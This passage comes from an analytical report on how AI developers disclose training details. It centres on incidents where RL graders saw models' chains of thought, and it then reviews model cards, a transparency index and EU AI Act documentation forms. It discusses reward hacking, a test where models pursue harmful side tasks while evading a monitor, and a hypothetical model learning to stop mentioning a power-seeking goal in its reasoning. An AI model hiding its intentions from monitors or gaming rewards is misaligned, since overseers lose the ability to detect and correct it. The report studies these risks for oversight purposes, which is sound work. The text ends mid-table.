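Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on its new model Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, disclosed a much larger error. Reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, the reasoning also reached preference models. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and another released model, Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic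 did not give the share of episodes affected for either. It also reported that filters with access to the reasoning had helped select some of the data for supervised fine-tuning. The update repeated the February report's statement that Anthropic does not train models in such ways, but added the word "generally".

The problem continued after April. Anthropic later reported the same error in Claude Opus 4.7, at 7.8% of episodes. According to a Benzinga article carried by Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and new controls were meant to bring the share below 0.1%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was moderately reassured that the company had disclosed so many mistakes, presuming that it was not leaving out the worst ones. The 0.1% target is also more believable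 than the old promise, "We do not train on the chain of thought", because engineers can measure and report a rate, while a single faulty episode makes the promise false.

Before the Mythos Preview run, Anthropic screened its training tasks for other faults, including reward hacks and mismatches between instructions and rewards, and fixed numerous problems. It also monitored episodes during training, and a key component of the monitoring system caught about 90% of realistic reward hacks in a test. But checks on how the model behaves, or on what a task rewards, can easily miss a fault in the text the grader receives.

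In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research guesses that many groups were building RL tasks in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. Redwood calls this wild speculation, but it fits the facts, and it would be another instance of the problem of many hands. Redwood also counts an earlier exposure in Claude Opus 4, which METR helped to clear up and which seems to have come from unclear priorities. It adds that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable reasoning, and that the company probably takes more care over the parts that matter more to its argument.

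### The incident at OpenAI

In the same post, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for seemingly keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning, noting that those models readily described their own intent to misbehave. Then, in May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had seen chains of thought too. OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft of its account, and Redwood published a response, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

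The graders were language models, and for GPT-5.4 Thinking the affected one graded 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI discovered this after it had released the models, by running a new system that automatically detects such grading over past training runs. Redwood's earlier praise was reasonable given what it could observe, which shows how little people can learn from a model's published reasoning about how the model was graded.

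### Reading samples of what the grader received

The simplest way to check whether the grader was given the model's reasoning is to read the exact text sent to it in a random sample of episodes. Reading the settings file is not enough, because it may show only what an engineer intended.

If a fault affects a share p of episodes, one random sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore

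1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the Mythos Preview error, p is 0.08, so 100 samples would miss it with probability 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00024, and catch it 99.98% of the time. For the earlier Opus 4.6 error, p was at most 0.0001, so 100 samples would have caught it at most about 1% of the time. A 95% chance of catching an error requires roughly 3/p samples, which is at least 30,000 for the Opus 4.6 error.

| Fault | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples catch it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
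|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | at least 2.7% | at least 93% | at most 110 |
| The example model | 2.4% | 91% | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Anthropic's target ceiling | 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% | under 1% | over 30,000 |

Redwood Research also proposes reading 100 samples, provided somebody tells the reader that exposed reasoning counts as a fault. A reader who recognises it only half the time in effect halves p. This hardly matters for the 8% error, which the reader still has a 98% chance of catching, but it matters much more for rarer faults.

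Even if 100 samples are all clean, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the share is below about 3%, not that it is zero.

Random sampling over the whole run is inefficient when faults cluster, as they did in all the Anthropic cases. If a mistake in a task's code exposes the reasoning every time that task runs, one sample from each kind of task will find it, however rare the task is. The example model's fault began when someone switched on a language check at episode 412,001. One sample taken just after that change would have revealed the fault, but a hundred samples from the first 400,000 episodes would have missed it. It therefore makes sense for developers to sample every task and every new version of the grader settings. Redwood suggests checking the most influential parts of training, such as the end, more closely.

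### Changing only the chain of thought

Redwood's second proposal tests whether the reasoning affects the reward. An engineer takes a finished episode, replaces only the chain of thought, and runs the grader again. If the grader always returns the same score for the same input, any change in the score proves that the score depends on the reasoning.

Language models used as graders vary a little from one run to the next, so the engineer has to compare any change in scores with that variation. Suppose a grader scores out of ten, and its scores for the same episode have a standard deviation σ of one point. Detecting an average shift of d points at the usual statistical thresholds takes about 16σ²/d² pairs of scores, which is 64 pairs for a shift of half a point and 160,000 for a shift of a hundredth of a point.

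The main advantage of this test is that software can run it on every task without anyone reading anything. But the choice of replacement text matters a lot. A grader may ignore a paragraph about the weather and still penalize "I'll edit the test so that it passes", so the engineer should insert confessions of the kind the developer most wants to preserve. Even then, a grader that receives the reasoning will pass if its scores happen not to depend on it, so reading samples is still worthwhile.

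### Scanning past runs automatically

A person would need 500 hours to review 30,000 samples at one minute each. Software can search every grader input for passages copied from the corresponding chain of thought, so it can catch even an error that affects one episode in a million. This search can miss reasoning that was summarised or reformatted before it reached the grader. It also works only if the developer has kept the grader inputs, which take up a lot of storage for a large run.

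OpenAI's scan found the fault after release. The same kind of scan could run during training and stop the run on the first match. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the Anthropic error when it first occurred would have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These estimates are rough because Redwood has not seen Anthropic's code, but even if they are off by a factor of ten, the effort is small compared with that of training a frontier model.

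### Did the accidents do harm?

Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

Training may have put pressure on the model's reasoning, because preference models saw some of it. A model that judges the quality of work could easily give a lower score when the reasoning states an intention to cut corners. If only programs that check the answers to physics problems had seen the reasoning, there would be good reason to assume there was no such pressure, because their scores depend only on the answer.

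Anthropic's tests of the reasoning itself gave mixed results. In one, replacing the chain of thought with a paraphrase did not hurt Mythos Preview's performance in mathematics, so the model was probably not hiding a code in its choice of words. This is little evidence about whether the model left reasoning out, since a paraphrase can't remove a thought that was never written down. In another test, SHADE-Arena, Anthropic tells a model to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Anthropic suggested two possible causes: the newer models had learned from older models' transcripts, and they sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in their answers, where graders could legitimately score it. Both also apply to Opus 4.5, so they don't readily explain the drop. The larger grading error, which Anthropic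 disclosed two months later, is another possible cause, but much else changed between the two versions, so this is suggestive at most. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's post, guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's, but that the accidents are not the main reason.

According to Redwood Research, OpenAI then compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't, and found no easily measured effect on the rewards. A monitorability score from OpenAI's earlier research stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unchanged, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. It ran further experiments to see how much grading of this kind it takes to alter a chain of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and they did not produce the changes OpenAI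 was looking for.

Retraining is the strongest of these checks, because it compares the model with a version that never had the fault. Together they make a large, general loss of monitorability unlikely. Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI, and says that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have felt about deploying the affected models. (Redwood would like to do more reviews of this sort for AI companies, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. It did press OpenAI to add missing facts before publication.)

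The remaining 20% comes from harms too rare for these measurements to detect. Redwood describes a hypothetical model that mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and a grader that penalizes it only in those episodes. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change to the rest of its reasoning or its monitorability score. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this was unlikely but could not share their justification, so outsiders cannot check it.

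The comparison of graders would not rule this out. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. Redwood points out that such graders might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so the comparison could miss an effect that changed one score in a hundred. In another of Redwood's scenarios, access to the reasoning shifts the score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. If those shifts all went the same way, the average would move by a hundredth of a point, and detecting that would take 160,000 pairs of scores under the assumptions above.

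The size of the training run determines whether such a slight pressure could teach a model anything. In the power-seeking scenario, the relevant share is 1.5% × 0.1%, or 15 episodes in a million. (Redwood gives a figure ten times larger, apparently by mistake.) That would be 15 episodes in the example model's run, probably too few to matter. But Redwood guesses that the GPT-5.4 Thinking run may have involved ten trillion tokens. The same share would then be 150 million tokens, or 30,000 episodes of the example model's length. OpenAI knows the true figure and treats it as commercially sensitive.

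OpenAI's experiments address part of this worry, since they used more affected samples than the real runs. Redwood finds them convincing for the properties OpenAI studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a habit of occasionally mentioning a bad goal might be far more sensitive to training, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test that directly. It estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the accident taught these models to suppress mentions of this kind. Even then, it expects that a model's reasoning would usually still reveal attempts to do damage. The developer would mostly lose early evidence of a problem with the model's goals, and later models trained on this one's outputs might learn the same suppression.

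That last route is one reason Redwood warns against concentrating too much on accidental grading. Models also learn from the transcripts of older models that had accidents in their own training, and rewarding tidy answers can make the reasoning tidier too. Some architectures could hide reasoning even without a grader. Redwood still considers the accidents a bad sign, because a company that relies on safety tests needs to know that its training did not interfere with them. This will matter even more once AI systems do most of the engineering.

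### What to put in an incident disclosure

The two companies disclosed different things, and a reader needs nearly all of them.

| What a reader needs | Anthropic on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026, as Redwood Research describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training affected | About 8% of RL episodes; no share for Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, perhaps of only a portion of the run |
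| Absolute amount | Not given | Withheld as commercially sensitive |
| Tasks and graders | Three groups of tasks; reward code and some preference models | Graders that were language models |
| Stage and duration | RL in at least three models; position within each run not given | RL in several recent models; length of the affected portion unclear |
| How the company found it | Not given | Automated scan of past runs |
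| What it reran | Nothing mentioned | GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Effect on the model | Unknown, possibly some | Monitorability score fairly constant |

Readers tend to fill in numbers that a company leaves out. In its review of OpenAI's account, Redwood Research mentions in passing that the fault affected 8% of episodes in all three Claude models, although Anthropic gave that figure only for Mythos Preview.

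The absolute amount is the hardest item to obtain, because it would help competitors estimate how much RL a company does. OpenAI partly got around this by comparing the number of affected samples in its released models with the number in its experiments, without stating either. A company could also give the exact figure to an outside reviewer in confidence. If it leaves the figure out of a public report, it should tell readers so. Anthropic's risk reports do this with a footnote wherever the company has removed something to protect intellectual property.

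A disclosure should also name the earlier public statements it corrects, since people will go on quoting those. For the example model, a complete one would fit in a paragraph:

> Our launch statement that no grader saw the chain of thought was wrong. In 24,000 of one million RL episodes (2.4%, about 120 million tokens), from episode 412,001 to episode 436,000, a check for mixed languages scored the whole output, including the reasoning. This affected every type of task. A duty engineer noticed it on 2 April, and we removed the check that day. We later repeated those 24,000 episodes without the check, starting from the checkpoint before the fault. A monitor reading the reasoning caught 63% of 400 planted cheats in the original version and 64% in the repeated one. We have not repeated the rest of the run. We now search all grader inputs for copied reasoning during training. We are withholding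 the text of the tasks, which an outside auditor has read.

Repeating those episodes uses about 2.4% of the RL budget and is possible only because the owner of D-047 kept the checkpoint. The result is reassuring, but with 400 planted cheats in each test, the tests could miss a difference of nearly seven percentage points by chance. The company should publish that margin too.

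## Describing architecture and training in public model cards

To learn how a company built its model, most outsiders rely on a document the company publishes at or near launch. A model card describes the model, while a system card also covers the safeguards around it and the tests it went through. If the example model's developer wrongly announced that no grader saw the chain of thought, it probably did so in one of these documents. Neither format was created to explain design choices, and companies fill in the relevant parts very differently.

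### What the 2019 template asks

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 conference paper, proposed a template with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Design is covered mainly under model details, which includes the type of model and the template's only line on training algorithms and parameters. The paper notes that developers may be unable to complete the training data section. The template has no field for why the developer chose the design or which alternatives it rejected.

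The template has these gaps because its designers were worried about models that perform well on average but badly for some groups of people. They gave most of the space to test results broken down by age, gender or skin type. A reader who wants to know whether a face classifier fails on older women doesn't need to know why the model has a certain number of layers.

Even so, the paper's sample card for a smile detector is informative about training. In one line, it describes a convolutional network (a type often used for images) that its makers pretrained to recognise faces, then fine-tuned to tell smiling faces from others, with cross-entropy loss as the objective. Some leading developers disclosed less than this about their main models in 2025.

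### How system cards differ

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in 2023, and developers now usually publish one for their most capable models. System cards focus on dangerous capabilities, attempts by outside testers to provoke harmful answers, and how well the safeguards worked. Anthropic's run to well over a hundred pages, but the general description of training takes up only a page or two.

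System cards sometimes contain design facts that no template would have asked for. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that reasoning had leaked into the reward signal. But companies decide whether to include such facts and whether to publish on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also mentions this delay and notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

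### Training sections side by side

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index and publishes each scored company's statements next to the scorers' comments. This makes it easy to compare how companies described their main models of May 2025.

OpenAI states in the system card for its reasoning model o3 that it trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) on chains of thought. When asked for all the training stages for the index, OpenAI pointed to the card and to a blog post announcing that it had increased RL training compute roughly tenfold. The scorers found no substantive information in this response, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

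Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of how it trained Claude 4. According to the description, the company pretrained the models on large, diverse datasets, then used human feedback, training on selected character traits, and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. The description names some techniques but omits their order and how much each contributed. The scorers add that Anthropic has described its training methods in earlier papers but has not made clear which of those descriptions apply to Claude 4.

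When asked how it acquired its data, Google listed what the datasets for Gemini 2.5 contained. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records web documents, code, images, audio and video for pretraining, followed by instructions with responses, human preferences and examples of tool use. Readers can guess the post-training stages from that list.

Without the product names, it would be hard to tell which company wrote which of these passages. Their only number is OpenAI's tenfold increase. All three companies have since released several newer models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns companies' model cards into trading cards, lets readers compare what companies disclose about models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. The most sensitive numbers are still missing, including how much RL was used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking.

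OpenAI gives much more detail in its card for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It lists a vocabulary of exactly 201,088 tokens and describes a small change to the attention mechanism that lets the mechanism ignore every token. For pretraining data, OpenAI says only that it used "trillions of tokens". This difference makes sense because the released weights reveal the architecture anyway, but not the size of the dataset.

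The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and also described how it made them. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* brings together the main passages from its papers. DeepSeek first pretrained a base model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens and extended the length of text it could handle in two steps. To make R1, it then:

1. fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of written-out reasoning;
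2. ran RL on reasoning tasks until improvement levelled off;
3. had the resulting model generate many answers, kept the good ones, added examples of writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned the base model again on the combined set of about 800,000;
4. ran RL a second time, on prompts of every kind.

A reader can check some of this. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the rule from the first section (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip must then have sustained 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is normal for a large run. According to the report, turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of what V3 had needed, including the work on an experimental version trained by RL alone. DeepSeek also names some of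 its rewards, including one for keeping the reasoning in a single language.

DeepSeek did not release its training data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the training. The European Open Source AI Index notes that the 1.5 million instructions used to fine-tune V3 are also unavailable, and uses DeepSeek as a test case for "open-washing", in which a company presents itself as open without doing most of the work that openness requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

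The fully open Olmo 3 release goes much further. Readers can check the training code to see what a grader received. They can also test a stated reason for a choice by rerunning a stage from a checkpoint with one setting changed. Mozilla describes a similar release in Switzerland, where a public consortium published the weights, data and training code of a national model. These releases are the fullest form of disclosure available, but they come from organisations that don't depend on selling access to their models.

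### Two training sections for the example model

A company that keeps its weights private can still write a useful training section. Here is one for the example model that isn't useful:

> Our model is an advanced transformer pretrained on a large, diverse and carefully filtered dataset. We then used techniques including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make it helpful, honest and safe. We are committed to keeping its reasoning readable.

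And here is one that a reader could test, including the correction about the graders:

> The model is a dense transformer with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The tokenizer and configuration file are public. We did not derive the model from another model or train it on another model's outputs. We pretrained it to predict the next token on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4.4 million chip-hours (8,000 chips for 23 days). We then fine-tuned it on 600,000 example answers, of which 40,000 refuse harmful requests. The model learned to refuse only at this stage, and customers can easily weaken this behaviour. When we fine-tuned the model on 2,000 harmless medical summaries, it refused 81% of our published test requests, down from 96%. Reinforcement learning used one million episodes (about 5 billion tokens), of which 60% were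 coding tasks, 30% mathematics and 10% writing. Programs scored the code and mathematics, and a language model scored the writing using the instructions in the annex. Graders received the task, the final answer and, for code, the changed files and test results. We withheld the chain of thought from them because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to conceal its intentions. For the same reason, we rejected a proposal to let graders penalise stated plans to cheat. However, in 24,000 episodes (2.4%), a check for mixed languages also scored the reasoning. We have removed that check and published a correction. We do not disclose the text of the reinforcement learning tasks or the composition of the pretraining data.

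Unlike the shorter version, the longer version, like a precise entry in a design record, can be checked and found wrong. Anyone can compare the parameter count with the layers and width, or divide the FLOP by the chip-hours to see whether the chips could have run that fast. The hospital software company from the first section could repeat the refusal test on its own fine-tuned copy, and would know to do so before letting patients use it.

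An auditor could check the paragraph on graders, and so could an employee who has read entry D-047, but the public can't. Giving the reason and the rejected alternative also lets outside researchers argue with the decision.

Companies usually treat figures like these as trade secrets. But a developer that wants to hide the size of its model could delete the first two paragraphs and publish the rest. A competitor would learn much less from the paragraph on what graders saw than from the parameter count.

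### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most thorough measure of how much companies disclose. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (data, computing power, methods), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 each. The average was about 40.

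Seven companies prepared their own reports. The index team compiled the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent that searched for material the team had missed. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89% of them. Companies could respond before the scores became final, which raised the average by almost ten points, partly because they clarified or added to their disclosures. A score therefore also reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise.

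The fall from the previous year's average of 58 is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team added 55 new ones and altered, split or merged others to produce the remaining 36, often making them stricter. Stanford HAI reports in its 2026 AI index that transparency declined in 2025. That is probably right, but most of the evidence comes from outside the averages. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). However, IBM and Writer, which sells models to businesses, raised their scores under the stricter indicators.

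Six indicators deal directly with design. For the three on the model's properties, Wan and colleagues mostly report how many companies earned the point rather than which ones, but only one distribution of the points fits all their figures.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Model stages | A clear and complete list of the training stages | About half the companies, including DeepSeek and IBM; not Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral or OpenAI |
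| Model objectives | The aim, the loss function or the measured effect of each stage | About half, including IBM; not Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral or OpenAI |
| Code access | Code that lets others train and run the model | IBM |
| Basic model properties | Inputs, outputs, components, size and general architecture, all of them | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Deeper model properties | Enough detail for an outsider to build the same network | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta |
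| Model dependencies | Any model this one derives from, and how; or a statement that there is none | The six with basic properties, plus Anthropic |

OpenAI earned none of the six points for o3, and Anthropic earned one for Claude 4. When asked about code, Anthropic said the information was proprietary. When asked about objectives, it said that each stage has many, which it does not list exhaustively. The scorers accepted that general-purpose training works this way but still withheld the point, reasonably enough, since the rules require only a description of what each stage was for.

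The five companies that described their architecture in full are the same five that released their models' weights. A configuration file normally comes with the weights, so this indicator mostly measures whether a company released them. Writer kept its weights private but still disclosed the size and general architecture of its model, so a company with closed weights apparently doesn't have to disclose as little as OpenAI or Google. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored far better on what goes into a model, perhaps because their customers take on some of the risk and ask more questions.

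### What a score leaves out

A developer can get a full score on design and still leave much undisclosed. For the RL stage of its Granite models, IBM wrote that it used a standard algorithm to favour "helpful, safe, and high-quality responses". Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives IBM the point, but a reader still doesn't know who or what judged the responses, or what instructions they followed. None of the 100 indicators covers what graders rewarded or could see, so the developer of the example model could earn all six design points without mentioning that its graders saw any reasoning.

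The index also rewards disclosure without checking that the information is true, as its code indicator makes plain: the released code "does not need to match the code used internally". Some consistency checks are possible all the same. IBM reported that it trained Granite 3.0 8B for 120 days on 768 chips and used 832,102 chip-hours. Running continuously, 768 chips would use that many hours in 45 days. The longer period may include pauses or other work, and IBM's figures for energy, carbon and cost all follow correctly from the chip-hours. But IBM earned the points for duration and hardware without having to explain the gap. (The model formally under review was a later version, Granite 3.3, as Stanford CRFM (2025) lists it.)

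Every indicator counts equally, so a company scores as many points for describing the objective of each training stage as for reporting how much water its data centre used. The index covers one model per company. The team assessed o3 for OpenAI, so the company's detailed account of the gpt-oss architecture did not raise its score. The index also excludes non-profit developers, such as the Allen Institute, which makes the Olmo models.

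No 2026 edition of the index had appeared by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the heads of the largest companies have promised more openness. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as wanting the company to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that the public deserves to know what is going on. She proposes that they start by publishing every model's training compute, which they already know and could release immediately. Only IBM and Writer had done so in the 2025 index. This would be a useful start because compute limits the possible sizes of the model and its dataset, though it reveals nothing about the rewards used in training.

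### How developers write model cards

Thousands of smaller developers also write cards, mostly for models they share on platforms such as Hugging Face. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared what experts want from model documentation with what developers provide. They drew 43 requirements from 26 guidelines on AI ethics, three documentation templates, three earlier studies of model cards, and ten actual cards. Five of the ten cards came from a group the earlier studies had praised, and the other five were for models popular on Hugging Face in early 2025.

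All ten cards explained something about the quality of the training or evaluation data, the process or the results. Four of the five praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, but only two of the five popular ones did. None described how the developer would keep the model accurate over time or make it possible to audit. Ten cards are too few to support percentages. The typical card is probably worse than these, because the researchers chose half of them from cards with a good reputation. They suspect the 2019 template is partly to blame because it put ethics in a vaguely worded section near the end. By the same reasoning, developers will rarely give the reasons behind a design if the template has no field for them.

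The requirements deal mainly with ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and safety. A developer could meet many of them without explaining in its model card why it chose one reward over another.

*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why model cards turn out as they do. It reports interviews with 17 developers who document generative models on open platforms. Earlier studies of conventional machine learning had found that people generally knew what to write but lacked time, clear instructions or support from managers. The developers interviewed here were often unsure what belonged in a card at all, and some questioned whether the norms of responsible AI applied to open-source work. The developers also struggled to measure properties such as bias, for which the available tests are poor, and did not know whether the original developer, the person who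 fine-tuned the model or the company using it should report them.

These findings probably don't apply to the largest companies, which know how many layers their models have and choose not to publish the number. But they matter for everyone who builds on those companies' models. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, in which some base models had tens of thousands of descendants, often less thoroughly documented than the original. They also cite an industry study that found certain fine-tuned models 21 times as likely to produce toxic content as the models they were built from. Someone who fine-tunes the example model can describe their own changes, but knows about its graders only what the first card disclosed, and can't supply anything the developer left out.

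## Giving design information to regulators and customers

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document much of what a vague model card leaves out. Regulators and customers can obtain parts of that documentation. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The example model's training took 63 times that amount.

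Many large developers meet the duty by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, so it must show in other ways that it meets the act's transparency rules. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act, although it exempts models under a free and open-source licence from these documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

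### The Model Documentation Form

The code's *Model Documentation Form* lists what a signatory must have documented by the time it puts a model on the EU market. Each item has tick boxes for three possible recipients: the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models; national authorities; and downstream providers, the businesses that build the model into their own products.

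*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani) says that developers should give customers the information meant for them without being asked. The AI Office receives information only on request, and its request must state a legal basis and a purpose and cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. The developer updates the documentation when the model changes and keeps old versions until ten years after launch.

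These are the fields that deal with design, with entries for the example model:

| Field and recommended length | AI Office | National authorities | Customers | Entry for the example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (20 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Dense transformer for text, which uses all its parameters for every token" |
| Design specifications (100 words) | Yes | Yes | No | See below |
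| Training process (400 words) | Yes | Yes | No | See below |
| Decision rationale (200 words) | Yes | Yes | No | See below |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range | 7.0 × 10¹⁰; "50–100 billion" |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No | 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens; 2 × 10¹³ |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, one significant figure | A range | No | 2 × 10¹ days and 2 × 10⁵ chip-days; "less than 1 month" |
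| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²⁴ |

The precision for exact figures is a minimum. The last cell is ambiguous. The exponent in 6.3 × 10²⁴ is 24, but the nearest power of ten is 10²⁵, which is the threshold for the act's strictest duties. Two honest developers could round the same figure differently and give a national authority opposite impressions of whether their models reach the threshold.

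### The longer fields

The three written fields might read like this for the example model:

> The model has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. We chose a dense network, despite its higher cost per answer, because a mixture of experts was less stable in two small trials. We assumed that we would serve the model from machines with eight chips, which ruled out anything much larger. We trained it from random weights to predict the next token in one pass over 15 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on 600,000 example answers, including 40,000 refusals. We taught refusals only in fine-tuning because we could quickly repeat that work, but a customer's own fine-tuning easily weakens them. In reinforcement learning, programs rewarded code and mathematics that passed tests or matched reference answers, and a language model rewarded writing that satisfied written instructions.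 We used programs wherever they could check an answer because a language model's scores are noisier. Graders were meant to see only final answers and test results, so that we could use the chain of thought to catch cheating. Our safety committee approved this before the run, four votes to one, on weak evidence from two small runs. In 2.4% of episodes, one check also scored the chain of thought.

All three entries fit well within the recommended lengths, so developers have room to be specific. But a developer could fill in the form and reveal very little. The official sample answer for the training process describes pretraining with a standard loss, then post-training on human preferences "to align the model with human values". It doesn't mention who expressed those preferences or what instructions they followed. A company that gave this little detail would tell the AI Office about as much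 as OpenAI or Google tells the public.

The form has no field for what graders reward or what they can see. That information belongs under "what the model is designed to optimise for" or, if the developer considers it key, among the key design choices. The AI Office can request information beyond the form when its tasks require it, so a good entry mainly helps officials decide what to ask about next.

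A teacher model, meaning one whose outputs the developer used to train a new model, is also easy to miss. The field for model dependencies covers only models that the developer modified or fine-tuned. The developer would name a teacher model in the field on how it obtained its data, and customers don't receive that field.

### What customers can find out

The hospital software company that wants to adapt the example model would learn from the form that the model is a dense transformer with 50 to 100 billion parameters. It would also learn the accepted inputs, the licences and the technical means of integration, but nothing about how the developer trained the model. This largely confirms Winecoff and Bogen's low expectations of the act's documentation.

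Oliver and Bommasani's chapter obliges signatories to give customers, on request, the additional information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their product, or to comply with the act themselves. Signatories must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, but may still protect their trade secrets. The rule seems to clearly cover a question about how far the refusal rate falls after fine-tuning on medical text, but probably not a request for the grader's instructions. A customer would have to know that fine-tuning can weaken refusals to think of asking about it, and staff at the hospital's supplier may not know this.

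A customer that modifies a model heavily enough becomes a provider, with documentation duties limited to the modification. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at roughly a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning on a few thousand medical summaries would use far less.

### Checking the numbers against each other

In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups point out that the act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, including those about compute. The AI Office could start by checking arithmetically whether the figures on the form are consistent, because they constrain one another.

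The rule from the first section (6 × parameters × tokens) gives the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the example model's developer reported. Rounding the inputs to two significant figures can change the result by about 4%, so a larger gap between the calculated and reported figures needs an explanation.

Chip time provides another check. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision (9.89 × 10¹⁴, to be exact). Large training runs lose much of that to waiting and to moving data between chips, and sustaining 40% is respectable. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the pretraining run should take

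6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 184,000 H100-days

or 23 days on 8,000 chips. The form requires only one significant figure here. An entry of 2 × 10⁵ could mean anything from 150,000 to 250,000 H100-days, which corresponds to chips running at between 49% and 29% of their peak. This is precise enough to expose a gross error but not a small omission.

Suppose the developer had reported different numbers:

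| Reported figures | What the AI Office would calculate | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
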